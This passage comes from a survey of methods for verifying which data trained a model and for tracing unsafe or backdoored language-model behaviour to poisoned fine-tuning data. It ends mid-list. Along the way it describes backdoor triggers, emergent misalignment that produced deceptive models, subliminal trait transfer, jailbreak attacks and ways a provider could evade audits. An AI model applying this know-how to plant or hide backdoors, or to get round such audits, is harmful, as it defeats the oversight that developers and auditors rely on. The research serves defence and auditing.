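Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order for the data. Because a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, the verifier can also check whether each checkpoint does so on the batch that the log puts before it. In 2023, this method caught all the published attacks on training logs. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the developer must show the verifier its data, weights and code, and that the method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the data aren't fully known in advance.

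Later work found a more serious gap. A model that remembers its declared data may also have been trained on undeclared data. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dishonest training provider that nudged the weights of a language model, Qwen3-4B, towards wrong answers on 100 chosen predictions that had been close calls. The attack flipped 86 per cent of them, both with no check in place and when the provider also had to pass a simplified version of the memory check. A similar attack on an image network flipped all ten chosen predictions while lowering overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

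Replaying the training steps was a better defence, but comparing weights worked only over short intervals. None of the Qwen predictions flipped when the verifier compared weights after every step, but all of them did when it compared weights only every 2,000 steps. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead, and set the allowed difference in advance by measuring how much honest runs differ across ten types of graphics processor. None of the chosen predictions flipped under this check, even at intervals of 2,000 steps. Replaying a random 5 per cent of the intervals added a 14.3 per cent overhead to training.

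That success rate applies only to intervals that the verifier replays. If a run has 500 intervals and the verifier replays 25, a provider who cheats in one interval has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who cheats in ten has about a 60 per cent chance. Su and colleagues therefore require the provider to put down a deposit, which it forfeits if caught. This deters a provider trying to save money on computing, but it may not deter a poisoner who values one backdoor more than the deposit. The method also needs public training data and a panel of verifiers with an honest majority.

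*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update instead of every two-thousandth. A program on the developer's machine signs fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after each update, and immediately replays a random 1 per cent of updates. On language models with up to 2 billion weights, training with this method took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The method caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. In the same tests, the memory check of Choi and colleagues did not reliably catch additions.

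In these tests, the false data were spread evenly over the run. Replaying 1 per cent of updates catches a developer who falsifies $k$ updates with a probability of about $1-0.99^k$, which is 99 per cent for 460 updates but only 10 per cent for ten. The developer might therefore put the false data into a few batches, though it is unclear how well their effect would survive the rest of training. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the signing program, even though it runs on the developer's own computer.

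### Commitments and cryptographic proofs

Signed commitments are the least demanding protection. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the whole dataset, usually a Merkle root. To get the root, it hashes each document, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any document later would change the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) adds a ledger that records the batch and a commitment to the weights after each step or at chosen checkpoints. An auditor then checks that the root matches the documents, the ledger's chain of entries is unbroken and starts and ends with the right models, and the reported results agree with the ledger.

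None of these checks repeats a training step, so a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. *Attestream* (2026), a system that records data deliveries on a blockchain, has the same limit. Its records can prove that a buyer received the data and registered a model, but not that the buyer trained the model on that data.

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap by letting the developer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private numbers in it. In the scheme described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, and a shared random seed can determine which examples go into each batch. For every update, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the new weights follow from the old ones. The developer then combines these proofs into one that is quick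 to check. Yadav and colleagues suggest such proofs as a defence against their attack, since the doctored weights don't follow from the declared training.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reports that *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, although the fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. For *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the survey lists 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors, but doesn't give a model size.

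Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a large language model this way. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that doing so would take too much computation, and instead proves that a committed model reaches a certain score on text the auditor chooses after the commitment. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long its training lasted. The proof stops a company from swapping in a different model for the audit, but it contains no information about the training data.

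In any such scheme, the developer should have to commit to the model before the auditor reveals any queries. A developer who sees the audit data first can tailor the model to them, as the company in Yadav and colleagues' experiments did with the test images. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier protocols for certifying models. Most either didn't specify when the developer learns the audit data or assumed that the developer's data or model could be trusted.

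Forging can also be possible even when the proof is valid. A developer that must remove someone's data can look for permitted batches whose updates closely match those of the forbidden ones, train on them, and truthfully prove that it did. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has deleted data, includes defences against two known ways of doing this.

Ideally, an auditor would get proof that the attribution scores are correct as well as proof of the training record. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers an auditor's questions about them with further proofs. In principle, the auditor could request influence scores this way. The developer would keep its data private but not its training method, because the proof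 exposes the procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. The developer could still train many models honestly and submit the one whose scores it liked best, unless it had to register the data, the procedure and the random seed before the first run.

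## Tracing unsafe language-model behaviour to fine-tuning data

Even if the developer has been honest about the model and the training record, an auditor who sees the model give a dangerous answer has to find out which training examples taught it to do so. Most research on this problem concerns fine-tuning, which means further training a language model on example questions and answers. The fine-tuning sets in these studies range from a few hundred to about a million examples, few enough to score one by one.

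### How an audit works

A full audit has six steps:

1. Collect unsafe answers to use as queries. They can be the model's own answers or harmful answers from a public collection.
2. Choose an attribution method and a measure of the behaviour, such as the loss on the whole answer or the logit of one decisive word.
3. Score every training example against every query and average the results.
4. Read the highest-scoring examples, then remove the ones that seem responsible or simply the whole top of the list.
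5. Retrain the model without them. For comparison, also retrain after removing the same number of examples at random.
6. Put new questions to the retrained models and compare how often they give unsafe answers.

Many experiments stop after the third step. The researchers planted the bad examples themselves, so they can check how many rank near the top. This shows whether the method finds data labelled as bad, but they have to retrain the model to learn whether those data caused the behaviour.

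### Harmful answers among ordinary ones

RepT, a method from Li and colleagues, gives the best detection results. It compares training examples with the query at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 250 of which had harmful answers, all three models complied with at least 99 per cent of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5 to 11.4 per cent after training on clean data.

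In the backdoor test, the trigger was the letters "TY" at the start of a prompt, which changed the sentiment of the answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of the 250 highest-ranked examples that were planted. Of the methods compared with RepT, LESS was the best at finding harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers: RepT | Harmful answers: LESS | Backdoor: RepT | Backdoor: LESS |
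|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 98.8 | 24.0 | 99.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 96.6 | 29.2 | 99.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 99.2 | 24.3 | 99.9 | 4.9 |

These tests were easier than a real audit. The harmful examples differed from the ordinary ones in subject as well as intent, because the ordinary ones were general instructions. In the backdoor test, every poisoned prompt and every query began with the same letters, which means the investigator already knew the trigger. RepT also uses only two positions in each example, and no test included an attacker who knew that.

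### Mistaking refusals for harmful answers

Developers often add refusals of harmful requests to their fine-tuning data to make a model safer. A refusal covers the same subject as the harmful answer it replaces, which makes attribution less reliable. In their attribution benchmark *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with 66 to 121 refusals added to the ordinary data.

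The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three collections of unsafe examples. A random ranking would score about 0.01. The last two rows show classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text and don't use attribution.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
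| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Wildguard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most suspicious examples, so deleting the highest-ranked examples would have removed some of the data that teach the model to refuse. RepT might do better, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually start with different words, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it.

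Jiao and colleagues first used queries that were harmful answers from the same collections as the planted examples. Detection became far less accurate when they used the model's own worst answers instead. For a model with 1 billion weights, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, which is no better than chance. They attribute this to noise in the gradients of generated answers. The drop is a serious problem for auditors, who normally start with something the model has written. Replacing that answer with a cleaner example of the same kind of harm may help, but the auditor is then tracing a category of behaviour instead of the answer that prompted the audit.

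Long harmful answers add to the noise because most of their words are harmless. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports that the contribution of these harmless words can overwhelm that of the few words that matter. As its title suggests, the paper removes this noise from the representations used for scoring.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained their models without each method's 30 top-ranked examples, this time with no refusals in the data. Before the removal, the 8-billion-parameter model gave answers of the most harmful grade to 40.7 per cent of ToxicChat prompts. Removing the examples chosen by LESS cut this to 22.7 per cent, and removing Wildguard's cut it to 27.3 per cent. But a model that had never seen the unsafe examples scored 32.0 per cent, so part of the improvement is probably chance.

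Representation similarity had almost perfectly identified the planted examples from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Yet removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the rate of the most harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 60.0 to 74.0 per cent. These rates are averages over five sets of answers, not five training runs, so they don't measure how much the results vary between retrainings.

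### Insecure code and general malice

Harmful training examples don't always resemble the behaviour they cause, as they did in all these tests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

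An auditor who searched the training data for malicious advice would find none. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, asked whether the link is visible in the gradients. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses an example's gradient in each layer to a 32-by-32 table, then approximates the table by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$. The score of training example $z$ for query $q$ is

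$$s(z,q)=\sum_{\ell}\left(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(q)\right)\left(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(q)\right),$$

which equals the product of the two approximated gradients. This is close to TracIn with a single checkpoint. To save time, the sum includes only layers in the last four blocks of the network.

They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones against harmful answers that misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to code. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one (0.5 is chance).

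| Model used for the gradients | Model that gave the harmful answers | Gradients after insecure-code training | Gradients before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24B | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The Mistral result is good evidence that training on insecure code and training on malicious answers move that model's weights in related directions. The Qwen result is much weaker, because an AUC of 0.604 means the secure program outscores the insecure one in about 40 per cent of pairs, and the AUC was already 0.552 before the model became misaligned. When Reddy and colleagues gave the Qwen model harmful answers from Mistral, the secure code tended to score higher than the insecure code, so an auditor would have blamed the secure code.

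The gradients of the original models separated the two kinds of code poorly or not at all, so the developer couldn't have used the method in this case to screen the data before training. Because the test involved no retraining, it also doesn't show that the highest-scoring programs did more damage than the others.

Two other papers did retrain models. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples in datasets of insecure code, bad medical advice, wrong mathematics and misaligned opinions, then checks the ranking by training on filtered versions. The researchers found that examples of the same kind differ in how "evil" or sycophantic they make a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on examples with high influence scores led to more misalignment and training on low-scoring ones led to less. Choosing examples by how wrong and assertive they were worked less well.

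However, the most and least influential examples differed from model to model, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for their influence. An auditor may therefore be able to show that certain examples do more harm to one model without knowing why, or whether they would harm another model.

### Filtering almost a million examples

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the data looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to look for the cause in Tulu 3, a popular public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Their queries were 43,469 unsafe answers from a separate safety dataset. Scoring all the examples with a small Qwen model took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20 per cent of examples that ranked highest and named the remainder SafeTulu.

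To measure safety, Reddy and colleagues used GCG, a jailbreak attack that uses access to a model's weights to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The judge, an 8-billion-weight language model, graded every example for unsafe content, and the researchers removed the worst-graded 20 per cent.

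| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 per cent is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0 per cent, or 10.7 percentage points. The pattern is consistent across the three small models, and most scores on general ability tests changed little. On the 8-billion-weight model, random removal accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. A second attack leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, and SafeTulu lowered its success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

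Whether gradient filtering beats the judge depends on how much data is removed. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best at 10 per cent removal, with an attack success rate of 35.0 per cent. Gradient filtering gave 33.7 per cent at that level, a difference within the margin of error. It pulled ahead only at 20 per cent removal, where it kept improving and the judge did not. At 40 per cent, gradient filtering no longer helped either, and the attack success rate rose to 39.0 per cent, slightly above the rate for the unfiltered data.

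One likely reason is the same confusion that appears in *DATE-LM*. SafeTulu leaves out about 40 per cent of the examples in two subsets that deal with harmful requests, twice the overall rate, and the deleted examples that Reddy and colleagues print include a plain refusal. Deleting more examples would probably remove still more refusals. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that the judge may have run out of harmful data and begun removing examples that supported safety.

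It is also hard to say what was wrong with most of the deleted examples. In one mathematics subset, examples with a failed Python run were over-represented among the deletions by a factor of 1.71. Elsewhere, the filter disproportionately deleted short programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues speculate that the direct answers in such examples may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that these patterns are only suggestive. A developer can use the filter without an explanation, but would find it difficult to justify rejecting a supplier's arithmetic problems.

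### A backdoor needs the right query

A backdoor poses a different problem, because the model behaves well until someone uses the trigger. In the 2026 paper that describes the three choices behind every influence score, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Of these, 500 combined a certain kind of label and a trigger phrase with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger phrase with a different label and the correct answer, to catch methods that merely look for the phrase. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9 per cent of the time when a question had both the label and the trigger phrase, and was about 94 per cent accurate otherwise.

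The table shows how well TracIn found the poisoned data for each query, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scored 0.105.

| Query | Attributing the planted wrong answer | Attributing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Without the trigger | 0.308 | 0.165 |

With the trigger present and the correct answer as the target, the score was 0.061, close to the lowest possible value of about 0.052. The poisoned examples must therefore have been near the bottom of the ranking, which makes sense because they taught the model to avoid the correct answer. An auditor who knew the trigger and looked at both ends of the list could have found them. Without the trigger, no gradient method that Li and colleagues tried scored above 0.309 on any measure of behaviour they used.

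An auditor who has never seen the backdoor triggered lacks the query needed to trace it to the fine-tuning data, because the model gives no strange answers to ordinary questions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's tool for finding attacked inputs would help only if the inputs it examined included one with the trigger.

Knowing the trigger may not be enough either. TracIn scored 0.872 when attributing the logit of the answer letter, but 0.481 with the loss on the whole response and 0.104 with the loss on the explanation before the answer. The backdoor changed only the answer letter, so the explanation was unaffected. The other gradient methods, including TRAK and LESS, scored at most 0.221 with any of these measures. TracIn did about as well on Gemma 2 9B as on Qwen, but scored only 0.464 on Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned the backdoor less thoroughly.

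In a related test, Li and colleagues gave some questions wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Measures based on the answer letter found the wrong answers, with scores of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation found almost none of them. The pattern reversed for the mismatched explanations. An auditor therefore has to know which part of a response is at fault before scoring anything.

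Removal worked with the right query and measure. Li and colleagues deleted the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model three times. The backdoor's success rate fell to 5.3 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent when they deleted exactly the poisoned examples. The 500 deleted examples included 84 per cent of the poison and about 78 clean examples. The rest of the poison stayed in the training set but wasn't enough to preserve the backdoor. These errors hardly matter to a developer who wants a safe model, but they matter a great deal to a supplier facing an accusation.

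### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned questions are easy to recognise once an auditor knows about that backdoor, because their answers are wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe training data that would look harmless to a reader. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent. Number lists from a misaligned model also made a copy misaligned.

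The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues explain that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's, whatever the output is about. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor also spread through number lists, though it needed clean data to take effect.

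The fourth step of the audit, reading the top-ranked examples, is useless here because the auditor would see only lists of numbers. If someone suspected the file, retraining without the whole file would reveal its effect. Ranking the lists within it is probably much harder, because each contributes little and many others could replace it.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to the rare places in the number lists where models with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect. But finding them requires the model that wrote the data and comparable models with other preferences, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. The paper also found that the network's early layers were critical, whereas SimpleLoRIF covers only the last four blocks.

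A developer can't rely on screening the data for visible harm either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Accidents and opponents

In none of the attribution experiments in the table did an attacker design the data to defeat the method being tested.

| Experiment | Where the bad data came from | What made them hard to find |
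|---|---|---|
| RepT | Researchers planted harmful answers and a fixed trigger | Backdoor examples resembled clean ones apart from the trigger and the changed sentiment |
| *DATE-LM* | Researchers planted unsafe conversations | Refusals on the same subjects |
| SimpleLoRIF on insecure code | An existing dataset | Closely matched secure code |
| SafeTulu | An existing public dataset | Nothing in most examples looked harmful |
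| Qwen3-8B backdoor | Researchers planted wrong answers | Harmless examples with the same trigger phrase |

The papers on bad advice and on concepts also used data designed to induce misalignment, not to fool an attribution score. The 2025 paper on filtering takes a mixture of safe and unsafe examples as given. In the SafeTulu tests, the jailbreaks targeted the finished models, not the filter. Reddy and colleagues state that no adversary crafted their data. They compare emergent misalignment with poisoning because the two have similar effects, and they leave combining their method with poison detectors to future work.

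This gap matters because the scores are public and an attacker can compute them too. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who used gradients to select 100 innocent-looking examples from ordinary fine-tuning data. Training on these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. He and colleagues wanted to identify dangerous data, but the same calculation would help an attacker supply it. Their selection would probably rank high under a similar score, so a filter might catch it. An attacker who also tried to keep that score low would be a harder test, the kind Hammoudeh and Lowd ran on GAS with smaller models.

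### A lead, a filter or proof

The evidence is strong enough for an auditor to use attribution as a lead. A list that contains most of the responsible examples saves much reading, even if a fifth of it is wrong. When the text is visibly harmful, a classifier such as Wildguard is often the better first tool, since it doesn't confuse refusals with harmful answers and needs no query. Attribution is more useful when the text looks innocent, but the auditor then has to confirm the lead by retraining.

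Some evidence besides SafeTulu supports using attribution to filter out data that are harmful by accident. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) analysed 200 fine-tuning pairs meant to teach a small Llama model when to refuse. They flagged pairs whose main effect fell on features other than the intended ones. Retraining without these pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on every pair. Their ranking of the pairs is rough, because the scores rest on a simplified model of refusal that predicted the real model's decisions only 2 to 14 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

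A developer who filters the data should check how filtering affects the refusals and should test several removal fractions, because removing too much can undo the benefit. Passing the filter is not evidence that a dataset is free of backdoors, because the filter compares the data only with the kinds of harm the developer thought to include.

An attribution score alone doesn't prove that a training example caused a model's behaviour. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of interpretation methods, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) note that similarity between a training example and an output doesn't establish that one caused the other. They add that TracIn-type methods are poor at estimating the effect of removing an example.

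Retraining is better evidence, but a single run can mislead. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, LESS combined with the loss on the response found only 11 per cent of the poison, about as much as a random selection. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 examples it ranked highest and retrained, the backdoor's success rate still fell from 80.9 to 62.0 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 29.4 over three runs. Most of that fall probably comes from one run in which the model happened not to learn the backdoor properly. An auditor who saw only that run would have attributed the backdoor to 500 examples that were mostly clean.

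Retraining the model several times, with random removals as a control, can establish the narrower claim that a group of examples contained something the backdoor depended on. In the same experiment, the model gave the planted answer 81 per cent of the time with TracIn's 500 examples and 5 per cent without them, while removing 500 at random made no difference. To hold one supplier responsible, the auditor would have to isolate that supplier's contribution, for example by replacing its answers with trusted ones and retraining again. Determining whether the supplier meant any harm would require other kinds of evidence.

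## Defences against poisoned data and how they were tested

In the language-model audits, nobody had designed the bad data to escape the attribution method. Researchers working on image classifiers, federated learning and code completion have sometimes gone further and attacked their own defences. Their results are hard to compare, because papers call a defence robust whether it survived three standard attacks or comes with a proof. This scale separates the kinds of evidence:

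| Grade | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|
| 1. Known attacks | The defence works on attacks for which they tuned it. |
| 2. New attacks | With the same settings, it works on attacks for which nobody tuned it. |
| 3. Adaptive attacks | It holds against an attacker who knows the defence and designs the data with it in mind. |
| 4. Guarantee | A theorem limits what any attacker can achieve under stated conditions. |

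A useful report of an adaptive test includes what the attacker knew, whether the altered attack still worked and how much less effective the defence became. Poison that escapes detection but no longer affects the model does little harm. A guarantee may hold only under narrow conditions, so it isn't always worth more than a good adaptive test.

### Clearing innocent data by unlearning

Evaluations of traceback tools usually report precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the tools flag. Low precision leads to false accusations, and low recall can leave enough poison for the attack to still work.

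An early tool came from Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*. It starts with one misclassified input, the model and the full training set, and narrows down the suspects:

1. For every training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about it, meaning equal probabilities for all labels. Only the last layer is needed.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
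3. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it has no opinion about one cluster but still gets the rest right. This is a cheap form of unlearning, which tries to imitate retraining without the cluster.
4. Check the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, clear the cluster.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no cluster can be cleared.

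Removing clean data raises the proportion of poison in the training set, so the model should become more likely to give the wrong answer. For one backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 in the original model (corresponding to a probability of about 91 per cent), 0.02 after unlearning a clean cluster (about 98 per cent) and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one (about 0.1 per cent).

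Shan and colleagues tested their method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision was at least 98.4 per cent and recall at least 96.8 per cent in every case. An ordinary influence function scored under 69 per cent on both measures for the CIFAR-10 backdoor. On ImageNet, the influence function calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

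They then assumed an attacker who could read all the training data and knew the model's design, the training settings and the traceback calculation. The table gives percentages for a backdoor in a face-recognition model.

| Attacker's aim | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the poison resemble clean data | 99.5 → 28.3 | 99.5 → 95.9 | 98.9 → 96.7 |
| Blur the boundary with extra data | 99.8 → 21.0 | 99.8 → 94.1 | 99.9 → 98.7 |
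| Split the poison into two clusters | 99.8 → 97.1 | 99.8 → 97.3 | 99.9 → 96.9 |

A fourth countermeasure, which combined two backdoors, left precision and recall above 98.4 per cent. According to the paper's overview, the worst loss was under 4 per cent, but precision fell by 5.7 points when the attacker added extra data. The test in which the attacker tried to split the poison is the most informative, because the attack remained almost as effective and the tool still found it.

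Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could craft a misclassified input that makes the tool blame an innocent supplier. They did not test this attack. They recommend keeping reliable records of where data came from and having a person check the result before anyone acts on it.

### Tracing the owner of the poison

An investigator who wants to hold someone responsible needs to find the owner of the poisoned data. *UTrace* does this for systems in which several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read. During training, it stores compressed gradients from the network's last layer or two at several checkpoints. When someone reports a misclassified input, it proceeds as follows:

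1. Compute the input's gradient at the same checkpoints.
2. Score every training example by cosine similarity, as GAS does.
3. Average each owner's highest scores. The top 32 worked well on CIFAR-10, whereas averaging all of them would bury a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones.
4. Accuse the owners whose average exceeds a threshold, set so that ordinary errors lead to an accusation about 0.1 per cent of the time.

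With ten owners, one to four of them malicious, this method caught more than 95 per cent of the malicious owners behind a standard image backdoor and accused at most 0.02 per cent of the innocent ones. Results were much weaker for Witches' Brew, an attack that makes barely visible changes to images and leaves their labels correct. A malicious owner always ranked first, which would have given an investigator a good lead, but the threshold for accusing an owner caught a lone malicious owner only half the time and caught none when there were four.

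The researchers also designed attacks against tools that unlearn one owner's data at a time, using the same kind of approximation as Poison Forensics. They measured success by mean average precision, which is 1 when every malicious owner ranks above every innocent one. One attack cut the unlearning tool's score from 1 to 0.315, while UTrace's stayed above 0.99. Traceback starts from a misclassification, so the attack must have worked on the inputs they traced, but the detection results don't show how often it worked overall. They also don't show how UTrace would fare against an attack designed to defeat cosine scores, which the paper leaves to future work.

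Replacing approximate unlearning with full retraining can make the results worse. *UTrace* proves that if two owners hold the same poison, and the model can learn the clean and poisoned data together, removing just one owner's data doesn't change the set of best models. This is the any-one game with owners in place of examples. Cosine similarity avoids the problem because, for a given model, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist.

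### When honest participants look guilty

In federated learning, honest participants can have very different data. Suppose a backdoor makes the shared model label certain trucks as birds. An honest participant with many bird pictures also pushes the model towards "bird", so that participant may look responsible for the backdoor.

The tool FLForensics, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe, deals with this by computing two scores per participant. The server saves the shared model and everyone's updates every ten rounds. If $g_{i,t}$ is participant $i$'s update in saved round $t$ and $\alpha_t$ the server's step size, the attack score is

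$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot g_{i,t},$$

where the loss is measured on the wrong answer to the misclassified input $q$. It estimates how far the participant's updates made that answer more likely, much like TracIn. The label score repeats the calculation with an unrelated input and the same label. Even random noise will do as the input.

FLForensics clusters the participants by attack score and label score, and treats clusters with a positive average attack score as suspects. It then flags as attackers the suspects whose ratio of label score to attack score is below a threshold, which is the same ratio calculated from the suspects' combined scores. Suppose the suspects are an attacker who scores 10 for the attack and 2 for the label, and an honest owner of bird pictures who scores 6 and 9. Their ratios are 0.2 and 1.5, and the threshold is 11/16, or about 0.69, so FLForensics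 flags only the attacker.

At least one suspect cluster always falls at or below such a threshold, even when all the suspects are honest. Jia and colleagues therefore describe a preliminary check. If the two scores are similar in every suspect cluster, the investigator should treat the misclassification as an ordinary error.

Across five datasets and three attacks, the tool classified 95 to 100 per cent of participants correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8 per cent of the honest ones. When it used only the attack score, it usually flagged 10 to 16 per cent of them.

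Jia and colleagues also prove that the gap between label score and attack score is never larger for a malicious participant than for an honest one. The proof assumes that every malicious update favours the wrong answer at least as much as every honest update does, that the loss is locally linear, and that every participant takes part in every saved round. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an attacker who departs from the assumed behaviour.

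They tested several such attackers on CIFAR-10, using simple variations of a standard attack. One variation cut the attack's success rate from 68.2 to 20.0 per cent, and FLForensics then missed 35 per cent of the malicious participants but wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of the honest ones. Against a stronger variation, which succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time, it missed 10 per cent of the malicious participants.

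### Changing the query to see which scores collapse

A tool can also learn something from how attribution scores respond to changes in the query. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from the idea that poison depends on a specific link between an image and a wrong label. If an investigator breaks the link, the poison should lose its influence on the query. The method has five steps:

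1. Compute every training example's influence on one misclassified image and its wrong label.
2. Make several altered copies of the image, for instance by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and give each a random label.
3. Compute the influence scores again for each copy and subtract the original scores.
4. Flag examples whose influence falls sharply for nearly all the copies.
5. Retrain the model without the flagged examples, or use a cheaper method to remove their effect.

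The method needs several copies because many clean examples also lose influence on any one of them. Suppose a clean image has a 30 per cent chance of a sharp fall in influence on each copy. With one copy, the method would flag about 15,000 of the 49,875 clean images. If it required a sharp fall on at least nine of ten copies, and the falls were independent, it would flag about seven. Real falls are probably correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

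In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the influence of all 125 poisoned images fell consistently, while the 49,875 clean images showed no clear trend. Li and colleagues report that the method removed the effects of poison better than competing methods in every setting they tested, including Witches' Brew and two kinds of backdoor. High recall matters because, in an experiment they cite, a simple backdoor survived retraining without a random half of the poison. Mistakenly flagging some clean images did much less damage when they retrained the model without the flagged images than when they used methods that reverse the training on those images.

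The alterations are ordinary and not tailored to a particular attack. But the researchers tuned the thresholds on validation data, so the evidence does not quite show that the method works unchanged on new attacks.

### Finding poisoned code without gradients

Companies that fine-tune large code-completion models may not keep the gradients these methods need. CodeTracer, from Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, needs only the fine-tuning files, the user's prompt and the unsafe code that the model produced:

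1. A separate language model describes what makes the code unsafe and extracts the relevant snippet. The researchers call this description a fingerprint.
2. The tool divides the fine-tuning files into functions and uses embeddings to find a fixed number of files that contain something similar to the snippet.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

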